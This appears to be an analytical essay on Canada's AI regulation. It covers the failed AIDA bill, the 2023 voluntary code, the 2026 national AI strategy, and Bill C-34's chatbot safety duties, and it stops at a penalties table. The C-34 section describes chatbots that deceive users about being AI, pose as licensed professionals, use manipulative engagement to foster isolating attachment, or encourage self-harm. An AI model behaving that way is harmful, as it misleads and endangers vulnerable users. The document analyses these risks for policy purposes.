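The outside assessment was the biggest addition. A qualified third party would have had to check the supplier's compliance before the system first went on the market, whereas the Toronto firm could have checked its own work. The amendments would also have required "best efforts" to ensure that the public could identify AI-generated content, unaided or with free software. The government chose that standard because watermarking (marking output so that software can recognise it) was not yet dependable.

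A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. A company that offered a general-purpose chatbot and also intended employers to use it to rank job applicants would have had both sets of duties.

A separate rule applied to every AI system, whatever its risk, but covered only conversations. If someone could foreseeably mistake a system for a human, the operator had to make sure it promptly told them they were communicating with AI. Certain consumer products, such as talking toys, were exempt if they carried a prominent written notice. The federal government's own directive on automated decisions requires notice that a system is being used and a way to challenge the result. According to openparliament.ca, the Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire asked a witness whether AIDA should include the same. The November draft included neither requirement for people assessed by a high-impact system.

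### A stronger commissioner in the same ministry

The amendments would have moved investigative powers from the minister to the AI and data commissioner. The commissioner could have ordered a company to produce its accountability framework or to explain why it thought its system was not high-impact. If the company gave such an explanation, the commissioner would have had to tell it in writing whether its reasoning was right.

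The commissioner could also have audited a company directly, rather than only ordering it to arrange an audit, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to. During an audit, the commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested the AI system. The minister could still have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if those grounds were missing. The commissioner would also have published an annual report and exchanged information with other regulators, including those for privacy, competition, human rights and banking.

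These changes partly addressed the complaint that one ministry would both promote and police AI. But the commissioner remained inside that ministry, and the minister kept the power to order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister designated no commissioner, the minister would also have exercised the commissioner's powers.

### The voluntary code

While the bill was in committee, the government asked companies to commit to a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which Champagne launched on 27 September 2023, the day after he testified. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) described the code as "a critical bridge" to the coming law. The government had consulted for about six weeks and heard from 92 respondents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary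 Code of Conduct*.

The code has six headings: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Developers agree to assess foreseeable misuse, check training data for bias, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and keep a database of reported incidents. Companies that manage a system agree to watch for harmful uses and to label clearly any system that people could mistake for a human.

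Developers of systems for public use also promise to get outside audits before release, offer a free way to detect AI-generated content, and publish a description of the types of training data they used. The last promise goes further than the November amendments, which would have required developers to keep records about their data but not to publish them.

The code is voluntary, and it has no enforcement or penalties. Ten organisations joined the 30 earlier signatories in November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct*, 2024), and the ministry's list later reached 46. It includes the Canadian AI developer Cohere, IBM, Mastercard and TELUS. But the government had named ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of what the code should cover, and none of the four companies behind them is on the list, so the code could do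 little about the systems that most Canadians were using.

### What the committee heard

Many witnesses wanted Parliament to fix the bill and then pass it. According to openparliament.ca, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called C-27 "a step in the right direction" but made 15 recommendations to strengthen it. He noted that AIDA did not specifically address privacy risks, although the proposed privacy act would have applied to personal information in AI systems.

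Amanda Craig of Microsoft also saw a chance to move swiftly, provided that MPs adjusted the amendments on high-impact systems and the requirements for general-purpose and lower-risk ones (openparliament.ca). Todd Bailey, another witness, thought the high-impact classes were "a good start". He argued that Parliament had to start somewhere, since no list could capture everything that AI would become. But he found the definitions a little broad and told MPs that the general-purpose rules were causing problems (openparliament.ca).

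Business groups made the sharpest case against the breadth of the classes. In a March 2024 brief, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the seven classes had no link to any particular harm and no threshold of importance, so they would capture many low-risk systems. It wanted the employment class to cover only AI that made decisions without human review. The government's guide partly answered the objection by stating that a low-risk use within a class would need correspondingly little work. That would reduce compliance costs, but a company would still have had to carry out the assessment and keep the records. The Chamber's alternative has a bigger problem, because it would have exempted the Toronto firm's software whenever a manager looked over the ranking, even if the manager nearly always followed it.

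The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) called the bill fundamentally flawed and asked for a rewrite that would protect workers and public services. The digital rights group OpenMedia, in its published recommendations, criticised the government over Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. A federal action plan of June 2023 had committed departments to supporting that principle. Both objections were about whose interests the bill served, so better definitions would not have met them.

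Some critics mainly wanted AI and privacy handled in separate bills. Catherine Fortin LeFaivre of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce told IT World Canada that businesses arguably strongly supported passing the privacy part quickly, and that the committee's troubles showed how difficult it was to have both acts in one bill. According to openparliament.ca, the House debated a motion to split C-27 in two on 21 May 2024. The bill was not split, so AIDA could not advance until the committee had finished with the privacy part.

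### Stuck on clause 2

The committee met on C-27 on 8 April 2024 (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2024) and began clause-by-clause study that spring. Clause 2 of the bill contained the privacy act and clause 39 contained AIDA.

The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that MPs voted 11 to 0 on 22 May for a definition of sensitive information. The Conservative MP Ryan Williams then moved to remove the proposed privacy tribunal from the process and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* records Perkins's later explanation that his party saw the tribunal as an extra layer of bureaucracy. The government side defended the tribunal, and neither side gave way.

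The committee was still on that amendment on 26 September, four months later and after a summer break. The amendment's first change was on page 5 of the bill, and AIDA began on page 85. That morning's meeting lasted less than two hours, and most of it went to other business. MPs argued about subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries, and the chair let the officials who had come to answer questions about C-27 leave early.

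MPs also argued over who had caused the delay. Champagne had told reporters that the opposition had spent more than a year slowing the bill down. Perkins responded with a motion accusing Liberal MPs of filibustering at five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, according to the House of Commons minutes. The Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull denied this, saying members had been asking officials for clarity. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party agreed that the government had been delaying. Perkins also blamed the minister for leaving the bill waiting a year before second reading, though the wait had been ten months. Perkins eventually withdrew the motion, and the chair agreed to write to Champagne urging him to be more cautious in public.

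Masse wanted to save the work on privacy, but he thought it was probably already too late to get AIDA through the Senate, even if Parliament ran its full term. "I'm not sure whether we can legitimately get to the AI stuff," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

The committee had planned to pause for a study of credit cards and return to C-27 on 21 October. According to the House of Commons minutes for 23 September, it had kept the option to change that plan at Perkins's request. On 31 October it was still studying credit cards. It never reached AIDA, so it never voted on the seven classes or any of Champagne's other amendments to the act.

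Prorogation ended the bill on 6 January 2025. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, connected its end to "a historic bout of political turbulence". That is a fair account of the immediate cause, but by then the bill was more than two and a half years old, and the committee had spent its last months of work on a dispute about privacy fines. Fasken (2025) considered the chance of a revival in the next session remote.

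## The change of policy and the June 2026 strategy

After winning the election of 28 April 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation.

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at an Ottawa conference organised by the think tank Canada 2020. Global News reported him as saying that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (giving them too much weight) so that the economy could benefit from AI. He was describing Canada's future direction, but the remark can easily be read as a criticism of AIDA, and later accounts often present it as a verdict on the Trudeau government.

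He did not reject regulation altogether, but said he would focus it on data protection and privacy, according to CKOM. He said he did not want to saddle "the bucking bronco called AI innovation", but did want to stop it from kicking people in the face. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* adds that he called Bill C-27 "not gone". The bill had been dead for five months, so he presumably meant that the government might reuse parts of it. The privacy part returned a year later without AIDA. Solomon had therefore outlined the 2026 policy almost four months before he consulted the public on it.

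### A month to comment

The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary, reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions, making it the largest consultation in the ministry's history. Solomon also appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of 28 people from business, universities, think tanks and other organisations, who together wrote 32 reports. Close to 300 other papers and letters were submitted separately.

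ISED divided the task force among eight topics. Four members covered safe AI and public trust: an engineering dean, a law and business student, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, the Toronto AI developer. The three members who covered commercialisation all led technology companies.

The short deadline drew protests. More than 160 civil society groups and experts signed an open letter against the "national sprint", according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* by the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a Canadian coalition. Critics then set up a rival consultation with more time and fewer restrictions on what people could send in. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, called the timelines "simply unrealistic". The government had also expected the task force to consult and report within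 a month, but it did not publish the reports until early February. It never extended the deadline for the public. The strategy appeared seven months after the consultation closed, so giving the public another month would have done little harm, even though a government can have good reasons to hurry with AI.

### What respondents said about regulation

The government released its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). ISED had used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. Parts of the summary came directly from the models.

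On safety and trust, ISED reported that respondents wanted risk-based certification standards, independent audits and clear disclosure of where companies use AI. Many were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance". Under security, respondents also asked for strict liability laws, which can make a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. The summary included this demand for regulation, but it gave no figures for how many respondents "many" meant or how many disagreed.

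BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found that concern about harms was roughly as common as interest in economic benefits. The method is crude because someone who writes "regulation" may want more of it or less.

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used a more elaborate method to compare 2,757 English-language answers on safety and trust with the six sentences ISED had devoted to the topic. Software converted each answer and sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored each answer by its closeness to the nearest sentence. Mahajan counted a respondent as excluded if the score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

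By that test, the summary excluded 15.3% of respondents. The total means little, since about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below such a line. The differences between groups of respondents are more informative:

| Group, as labelled by Mahajan | Respondents | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
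| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The summary still reflected the views of some people who called for regulation, as the fourth group shows. It was furthest from people who doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account. Mahajan also found that six answers picked at random would have been closer, on average, to the public's responses than ISED's six sentences. That comparison is a little unfair to ISED, because members of the public probably write more like one another than like a ministry, and the software may be measuring style as well as opinion.

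Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found that the experts agreed on the importance of trust but not on regulation. Some wanted the government to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and cover technologies that Canada does not control. ISED's summary of the expert reports left out most of this disagreement. Geist himself relied on AI summaries of the 32 reports, so his method shares some of the weaknesses of ISED's. But Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to the ministry who looked through some of the reports, similarly wrote that the diagnosis is often "remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not" (quoted in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*).

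Attard-Frost argued in BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED's methodology would face severe scrutiny in scientific peer review. Using it, Attard-Frost added, was counterproductive for a government trying to build trust in AI. Even a perfect summary would not have shown what Canadians as a whole thought, because the participants had chosen to take part.

The larger gap is between the February summary and the June strategy. ISED's web page on the results, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, listed requirements for transparency, strong oversight and risk-based certification, along with enforcement and strict liability. In the strategy's foreword, Solomon wrote that its approach was "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach" Canadians had asked for. But the strategy's chapter on protection does not include independent audits or strict liability, and it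 does not mention fines.

### The ten actions in Pillar 1

Carney launched AI for All at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, noted that the strategy was late and that some of its contents had already leaked. The document, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is 50 pages long and has six "pillars". The first deals with protecting Canadians and their democracy.

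The argument for that pillar is mostly economic. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The government reasons that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, so protection should lead to wider use. This may be true, but it doesn't settle how much protection the government will think necessary. If the goal is adoption, the government might consider a label that reassures customers almost as good as a rule that makes products safer, and the label would cost companies less.

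Pillar 1 lists ten "key actions", each introduced by what Canada or its government "will" do:

| Promise | Instrument | Money or date | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "modernize consumer privacy legislation" | Act of Parliament | None | Yes, once in force |
| "introduce online safety laws" | Act of Parliament | None | Yes, once in force |
| "protect elections and democratic institutions" from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference | None named | None | Unclear |
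| "continue its review of the Privacy Act" | Review of the law on the government's own use of personal information | None | No |
| "invest $50 million" in the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funding | $50 million, no dates | No |
| "work on AI transparency", including watermarking | None named | None | No |
| "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and other countries on cyber and national security threats | Cooperation | None | No |
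| "create a Canada Trusted AI Certification program" | Certification | None | Apparently not |
| "renew funding" for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program | Funding | No amount or date | No |
| "accelerate" Canadian technology for fraud prevention, cyber defence and similar uses | Research, testing and deployment with police and security agencies | None | No |

Only the first two actions clearly promise laws that would bind companies. The privacy law is supposed to "enshrine a fundamental right to privacy", protect children's information and give people more control over their data. The online safety law has only the general aim of safeguarding "citizens, children, and customers".

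The other actions repeatedly use "will", but some are firmer commitments than others. Anyone can check later whether the government has kept its commitment to "create" a certification program. The commitment to "work on" transparency is too vague to check in this way, since a single workshop on watermarking would arguably satisfy it. The election promise uses the strongest verb, "protect", but has no bill, agency or budget. It does address a kind of damage that AIDA's definition of harm left out.

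The Privacy Act review covers federal departments, which AIDA exempted. The government promised only to continue the review and to consider transparency, privacy and international standards in it, so someone whose visa application goes through a department's AI system has no assurance of new legislation.

Some of the best-known promises appear only in the explanatory text above the list of actions. There the government wrote that it would give Canadians "legal tools to combat deepfakes", make sure chatbot interactions are safe, and strengthen privacy law against inappropriate uses of personal information, including surveillance pricing. The Protecting Victims Act, a bill the government had already introduced in December 2025, would prohibit distributing sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to the Prime Minister's announcement of the strategy.

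In the same passage, the government promises updated "laws and standards" to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias, but none of the ten actions mentions bias. The closest is a commitment in Pillar 2 to promote the national standard on accessible and equitable AI that Canada published in 2025. AIDA would have required the makers of high-impact systems to look for biased output and reduce it.

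### No timetable for the laws

In Carney's announcement, the government said that the strategy would introduce new legislation, investments and programs "over the next five years". This could give the impression of a five-year legislative plan. The strategy contains no such plan. Its dated targets are economic:

- up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031
- up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031
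- a world-leading supercomputer by 2031
- 60% of businesses using AI by 2034

Neither of the promised laws has a date for its introduction, passage or entry into force. By contrast, the government gave the Department of Finance until the 2026 budget to explore ways of encouraging people to reinvest their gains from technology companies in Canadian AI start-ups.

The difference is understandable, because a government controls when it introduces a bill but has less control over when Parliament passes it, and C-27 had shown how badly a schedule can slip. Still, the government could have given dates for introducing the bills, which were evidently nearly ready, since C-34 followed in six days and C-36 in eleven. The five-year period also extends beyond the next fixed-date election, so a different government might have to finish the remaining work.

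### Hiring, lending and health care

In the introduction to Pillar 1, the government wrote that AI systems "will make consequential decisions about Canadians' lives" in hiring, lending, health care and public services. AIDA's amended list of high-impact systems had covered largely the same areas. The strategy does not match its promises to these four areas.

The strategy is weakest on hiring. Like PIPEDA, a new federal consumer privacy law would not cover most job applicants. The Toronto firm that sells résumé-screening software could apply for a certificate, but none of the ten actions would require it to test the software for bias or require its customers to tell applicants that they use it. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government wrote that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI, but it did not give them a legal right to do so. Its most concrete commitment on recruitment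 is to spend $50 million over five years modernising the federal Job Bank, partly with AI that matches people to jobs.

On lending, the privacy promise is more useful, since banks are under federal jurisdiction and credit models depend on personal data. More control over that data might let a borrower correct a wrong entry or object to an improper use. But a lender can discriminate with data that is accurate and lawfully obtained. The strategy does not promise borrowers an explanation of an automated refusal, or a review by a human. (C-36 does contain rules on automated decisions, so the bill went further here than the strategy had.)

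In health care, the government mostly promised funding rather than regulation: $200 million for a first "AI mission" on health outcomes, $100 million to link health datasets, and another $100 million to expand a platform for hospital data. The benefits may be large. The strategy cites a study in which unexpected deaths on a Toronto hospital ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced an AI warning system. Its closest promises on safety are the standards work and the safety institute's evaluations. The Food and Drugs Act already covers AI that counts as a medical device, so the lack of a new law matters more for other software, which may include programs that decide which patients a clinic calls first.

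The strategy is most direct about public services, although it covers them in Pillar 3. The government committed to keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions and to buying AI tools that meet high standards of transparency, privacy and accountability. This policy governs the government's own conduct, and the government could change it without asking Parliament.

### The certificate and the safety institute

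The strategy describes the Canada Trusted AI Certification program in a single sentence, which says its purpose is to help people "identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace". The government did not specify who would certify products, which products would be eligible or what requirements they would have to meet. The renewed funding for the Standards Council is meant to support AI testing and certification, so the certificates will probably be based on technical standards.

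Because the certificate is voluntary, companies with careful products have good reason to apply, but a company with a careless one can decline and lose only the label. The government could strengthen the incentive by refusing to buy uncertified products. Its plan to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology firms would give it the leverage to do so, but the strategy does not link government purchasing to the certificate.

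The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, is to use its $50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". That is about 2% of the $2.3 billion in Riehl's headline, and equals the strategy's funding for a creative artists' program. The institute would gain no new legal powers. It could test any model that the public can use, but would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. If it found something dangerous, it could publish a warning but would lack the power to stop the release. AIDA would have given the minister a similar power for urgent cases.

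The promise to work with frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, also relies on goodwill. Most of these companies are foreign and Canada is a small market for them, so cooperation may get the institute earlier access than a Canadian statute would, at least while the companies are willing.

### Geist's transparency act and other early criticism

On the day of the launch, Geist wrote in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation. He did not object to the government abandoning a broad act on the European model. He thought that model had failed to catch on around the world and that the EU itself had struggled to implement it. He also praised the strategy's support for open-source AI and for artists who want to use the technology.

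He found the absence of clear transparency requirements "harder to understand". He had urged the government to pass an AI Transparency Act, which would require disclosure of where AI is used, which works are in a model's training data, and what demands governments and police make for user information. He considers transparency the most practical and most widely supported basis for regulating AI. The strategy included a promise to work on transparency, a reference to watermarking and a voluntary certificate.

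The first of these disclosures would address one of the government's reasons for AIDA, that victims of bias might never know that it had occurred. An applicant who knew that software had scored her résumé could at least ask questions or file a human rights complaint. The second would go further than the voluntary code of 2023, which covers only the types of data. Developers would probably resist it, since copyright owners could use a list of works to identify whom to sue.

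Disclosure alone would not require an employer to fix a biased system, and an applicant who learned that software had rejected her would still need someone to investigate. Compared with AIDA, Geist's act would cost companies less but leave more of the oversight to the public, journalists and existing regulators.

Geist called the privacy and online safety laws "necessary but not sufficient". He said that these laws and a better-funded safety institute would not solve risks such as those from automated hiring decisions and police use of AI. He also doubted the government's sincerity on privacy. On the day the government launched the strategy, it was pressing a committee to approve Bill C-22, which would make companies retain metadata, the records of when and with whom people communicate.

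Other critics mostly complained about missing detail. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) described the strategy as high-level and light on timelines. The Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Technology companies were more hopeful but had a similar complaint. In *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* (Deschamps, 2026), Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, said the strategy had no clear road map for turning Canadian AI firms into global competitors.

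The National Union of Public and General Employees wanted binding rules. Its president, Bert Blundon, said in the union's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy lacked the "strong legislation and regulation needed to protect people and the environment". He compared it to playing hockey short-handed and spending the whole game defending.

Carney responded on launch day that more information on the planned regulations would come in the following weeks, Riehl reported. The government followed through, introducing C-34 on 10 June, the day after the union published its criticism. The bills could provide the details that some people wanted about the promised laws, but Geist was asking for a law that the government had not promised.

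## Chatbot safety in Bill C-34

In AI for All, the government promised to make sure chatbot interactions are safe, and six days later it introduced a bill intended to do so. The first-reading text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would enact a Digital Safety Act with separate duties for social media and chatbots. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) counts it among the first Canadian statutes to impose direct safety duties on chatbot operators. These duties have had little public attention. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) led with the ban on accounts for younger teenagers, and most of the argument since June has been about that ban.

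### Bill C-63 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The government introduced its previous online safety bill, C-63, in February 2024. The bill covered social media, including live-streaming sites and sites where users upload pornography, but had no duties for chatbots. Its seven categories of harmful content were nearly the same as C-34's. C-63 also proposed harsher criminal penalties for hate crimes and a new way to complain about online hate speech under human rights law, which drew some of the strongest opposition. C-34 omits both proposals. C-63 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

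According to the Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the government added chatbots because they interact with users "directly and persistently" and sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations. The government also thought voluntary action by companies had not kept pace with the harm. It had reconvened its expert group on online safety between March and May 2026 to advise on new issues.

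Another, more specific reason was a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged it for possible violent activity. The company had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Under pressure from Canadian ministers, OpenAI said it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account to the police.

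The case showed that a private company had decided alone whether to call, using a threshold that few Canadians had heard of. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. MediaPolicy.ca writes that the victims' memory looms over C-34, and Marc Miller, the responsible minister, mentioned the town when he testified on the bill.

### What counts as a chatbot service

An AI system is a "chatbot service" under the bill only if it meets all five of these conditions:

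- it communicates over the internet
- people can reach it through a website or app that is publicly accessible in Canada
- it converses in natural language, with "adaptive, human-like responses"
- a person could use it, over several interactions or sessions, to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy
- its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance

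The fourth condition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. An app that sells virtual friendship meets it easily. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably does too, since a lonely person can come back to it every night. An airline's booking assistant might meet all five conditions if it runs on a general model and can chat about anything. The cabinet could exempt it by regulation, but only if the assistant "exclusively serves" a purpose that the regulation names.

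Several kinds of AI fall outside the definition. A customer-service menu with scripted answers is not adaptive. An assistant that a bank provides only to its staff is not publicly accessible. A model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop does not need to communicate over the internet. The Toronto firm's résumé-screening software does not hold conversations.

The bill does not mention models sold through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model. The most natural reading is that selling API access is not in itself a chatbot service, because the seller is not offering the public a conversation. The duties would fall on the company that built a public chatbot with the model. A start-up with ten employees could therefore have to control the risks of a model it did not train and cannot inspect. This reading is open to some argument, because the bill defines an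 operator as anyone who operates a regulated service "through any means".

The duties would cover a chatbot that meets the definition and has at least a minimum number of users, which the cabinet will set and may vary by type of chatbot. The cabinet could also add a smaller service by name if satisfied that it "poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada". A companion app with few users, for example, may be riskier than a popular homework helper. Even if the act were in force, it would not regulate any chatbots until the cabinet made these regulations.

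### The seven kinds of harmful content

Section 49 would require the operator of a regulated chatbot to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill defines harmful content as:

1. intimate content communicated without consent, including realistic AI-made nudes of an identifiable person
2. content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor
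3. content that induces a child to harm themselves, which includes encouraging an eating disorder
4. content used to bully a child
5. content that foments hatred
6. content that incites violence
7. terrorism or violent extremism content

A child is anyone under 18. Content qualifies as hatred only if it expresses "detestation or vilification" on a ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or religion, and is likely to stir up the same feelings in others. Content that merely offends, humiliates or expresses dislike does not qualify. The terrorism category exempts content with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or art.

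These definitions suit posts by people better than replies from software. For example, content counts as bullying only if it is reasonable to suspect that its purpose is to threaten, intimidate or humiliate the child. If a chatbot insults a 12-year-old, it is unclear whose purpose would count. The seven categories also omit fraud and false claims about elections, so section 49 would not require operators to reduce those risks. The Commission could prescribe measures to make the duty more specific, but it could not use that power to add a category.

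The bill's chatbot provisions omit two parts of the matching social media provisions. The first is a list of factors the Commission must consider when it judges whether a company's measures are adequate: how well they work, the size of the service, the company's technical and financial capacity, and whether the measures discriminate. The second is a statement that a company need not adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The omissions may be an oversight, but a small chatbot operator could reasonably worry that the Commission would hold it to the same standard as OpenAI.

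### Harmful behaviour

Section 53 deals with how a chatbot treats its users. An operator would have to take adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot will:

- pose as a human in a way likely to fool the user, or otherwise deceive people about being AI
- pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and give advice on that basis that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on
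- use "manipulative engagement techniques" to build or keep an emotional attachment, if this may lead the user to pull away from other people or lose touch with reality
- encourage self-harm, suicide or acts that could cause death or serious injury

The Commission could add other behaviours by regulation.

The rule on professionals covers advice based on a chatbot's false claim to be one. It is meant to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be a licensed psychiatrist and recommending that a user stop a medication, for example, but it would not cover the same bad advice from a chatbot that makes clear it is an AI.

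The list of harmful content covers encouragement of self-harm only where it could affect a child. The self-harm rule in section 53 is broader, requiring the operator to reduce the risk for users of any age.

The manipulation rule is probably the hardest to apply. An app might send a message such as "I was sad when you left" each time a user tries to log off. That looks like a technique for maintaining an attachment, but the Commission would also have to decide whether the message may encourage the user to withdraw from other people. The bill does not require proof that a particular user withdrew, which helps because such proof would usually come too late.

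### When a user is in crisis

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. The operator must have measures that make the chatbot immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services. Those services must suit the situation, be open at that moment, and let the user talk to a human.

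The bill requires an interruption and does not let the operator choose another adequate response. This makes compliance easier to check, but an interruption may not always be the best response. Someone who mentions a passing thought of suicide might find it easier to keep talking than to start again with a stranger. The bill does not specify how long the interruption must last or whether the chatbot may continue to offer support after giving the referral. It also has no express exception for fiction, so an operator would have to work out whether a user is describing her own feelings or a fictional character's. The Commission could settle some of these questions by regulation under section 52.

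Crisis services also need enough staff to answer. If millions of people use chatbots, even a small rate of false alarms could send many extra people to helplines, and C-34 does not fund helplines.

### When to tell the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a chatbot operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to provide and how to send it, but the bill would not require operators to report dangerous users. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The section does not mention imminence, which was part of OpenAI's threshold in 2025, but the Commission could add it to the guidelines.

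Under section 58, the operator would also have to tell the Commission what criteria and processes, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police. It would have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would have to omit the circumstances, along with anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. The criteria would normally be public, unless the operator could show that they were a trade secret or confidential business information.

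The words "if any" allow a company to have no criteria, but it would have to say so publicly. The government seems to regard this as a trial period. The minister would have to order a review of the act within three years of the review provision taking effect, and every five years after that. The review's report would have to recommend whether to make reporting to the police compulsory.

If the act had applied to ChatGPT in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose its threshold and could have compared it with official guidance. If the attacker had expressed an intention to kill, the chatbot should have interrupted the conversation and suggested a crisis service. OpenAI could still have decided not to call the police.

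A voluntary system has some advantages over a compulsory rule with fines attached, which would push companies to report anything ambiguous. The police might then miss the serious cases among thousands of dark jokes and short stories. But a company's interest in keeping its users' trust or avoiding bad publicity may not match the public's interest in safety. Three years is also a long time to wait for a recommendation, especially since the three-year period would not start until the cabinet brought that part of the act into force.

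### Children and the minimum age

The minimum age of 16 in C-34 applies only to social media services that the cabinet names. The bill would not bar a 13-year-old from having a chatbot account.

To protect everyone under 18, chatbot operators would also have to build in whatever design features the Commission prescribes. These could include special accounts for children, parental controls and "other age-appropriate design features". The strength of this protection is hard to judge because the act itself does not require any features.

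An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that its chatbot provides access to pornography would also have to verify or estimate users' ages. The bill defines pornographic content as a visual representation, so this rule would cover a chatbot that generates explicit images but not one that only writes erotic stories. A text-only companion app could therefore hold sexual conversations with a 15-year-old without having to check the user's age. Some of those conversations might still count as content that sexually victimizes a child, and the operator would have to reduce the risk of such content.

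The design features could also indirectly lead to age checks. If the Commission orders a safer version of a chatbot for minors, the company will need a way to tell which users are minors.

### The digital safety plan

Each operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission for each regulated chatbot and publish it in a form that is easy to read. Besides the police criteria, the plan must cover:

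- the operator's own assessment of the risks of harmful content and harmful behaviour
- the measures against those risks, how well they work, and how the operator measures that
- the design features for children
- the staff and other resources devoted to compliance
- how many complaints users made and what the operator did about them
- the topics and findings of the company's own research into harms from the chatbot

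The last item could be the most revealing, because a company whose researchers found that heavy users were becoming more isolated would have to summarise that finding for the Commission. The requirement also covers harmful behaviour not listed in section 53 if it risks significant psychological or physical harm. However, the published version may leave out trade secrets and confidential business information, and companies will be tempted to read that exception broadly.

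Outside researchers could ask the Commission for accreditation and then for access to the data behind a plan. They could not get chatbot conversations this way, because the bill excludes those conversations from the inventory of data that researchers may request. This exclusion protects users' privacy but makes it hard to check a company's claims about how its chatbot talks to people in distress.

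Operators must also publish user guidelines, name a contact person for concerns and provide a way to flag bad responses. A chatbot company need only confirm that it received a flag, while a social media company must tell the user what it did in response. Employees can report problems to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential. Requirements to label synthetic audio and images apply only to social media services. If a chatbot generated a fake video of a politician, its operator would have no duty to label the video under those provisions, despite being best placed to know it is fake.

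### Penalties

The Commission could order an operator to comply and impose administrative monetary penalties. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) summarises the maximum penalties. Each maximum is the greater of the two figures, and revenue means the whole corporate group's gross global revenue in the previous year.

| Conduct | Procedure | Maximum for an operator |
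|---|---|---|
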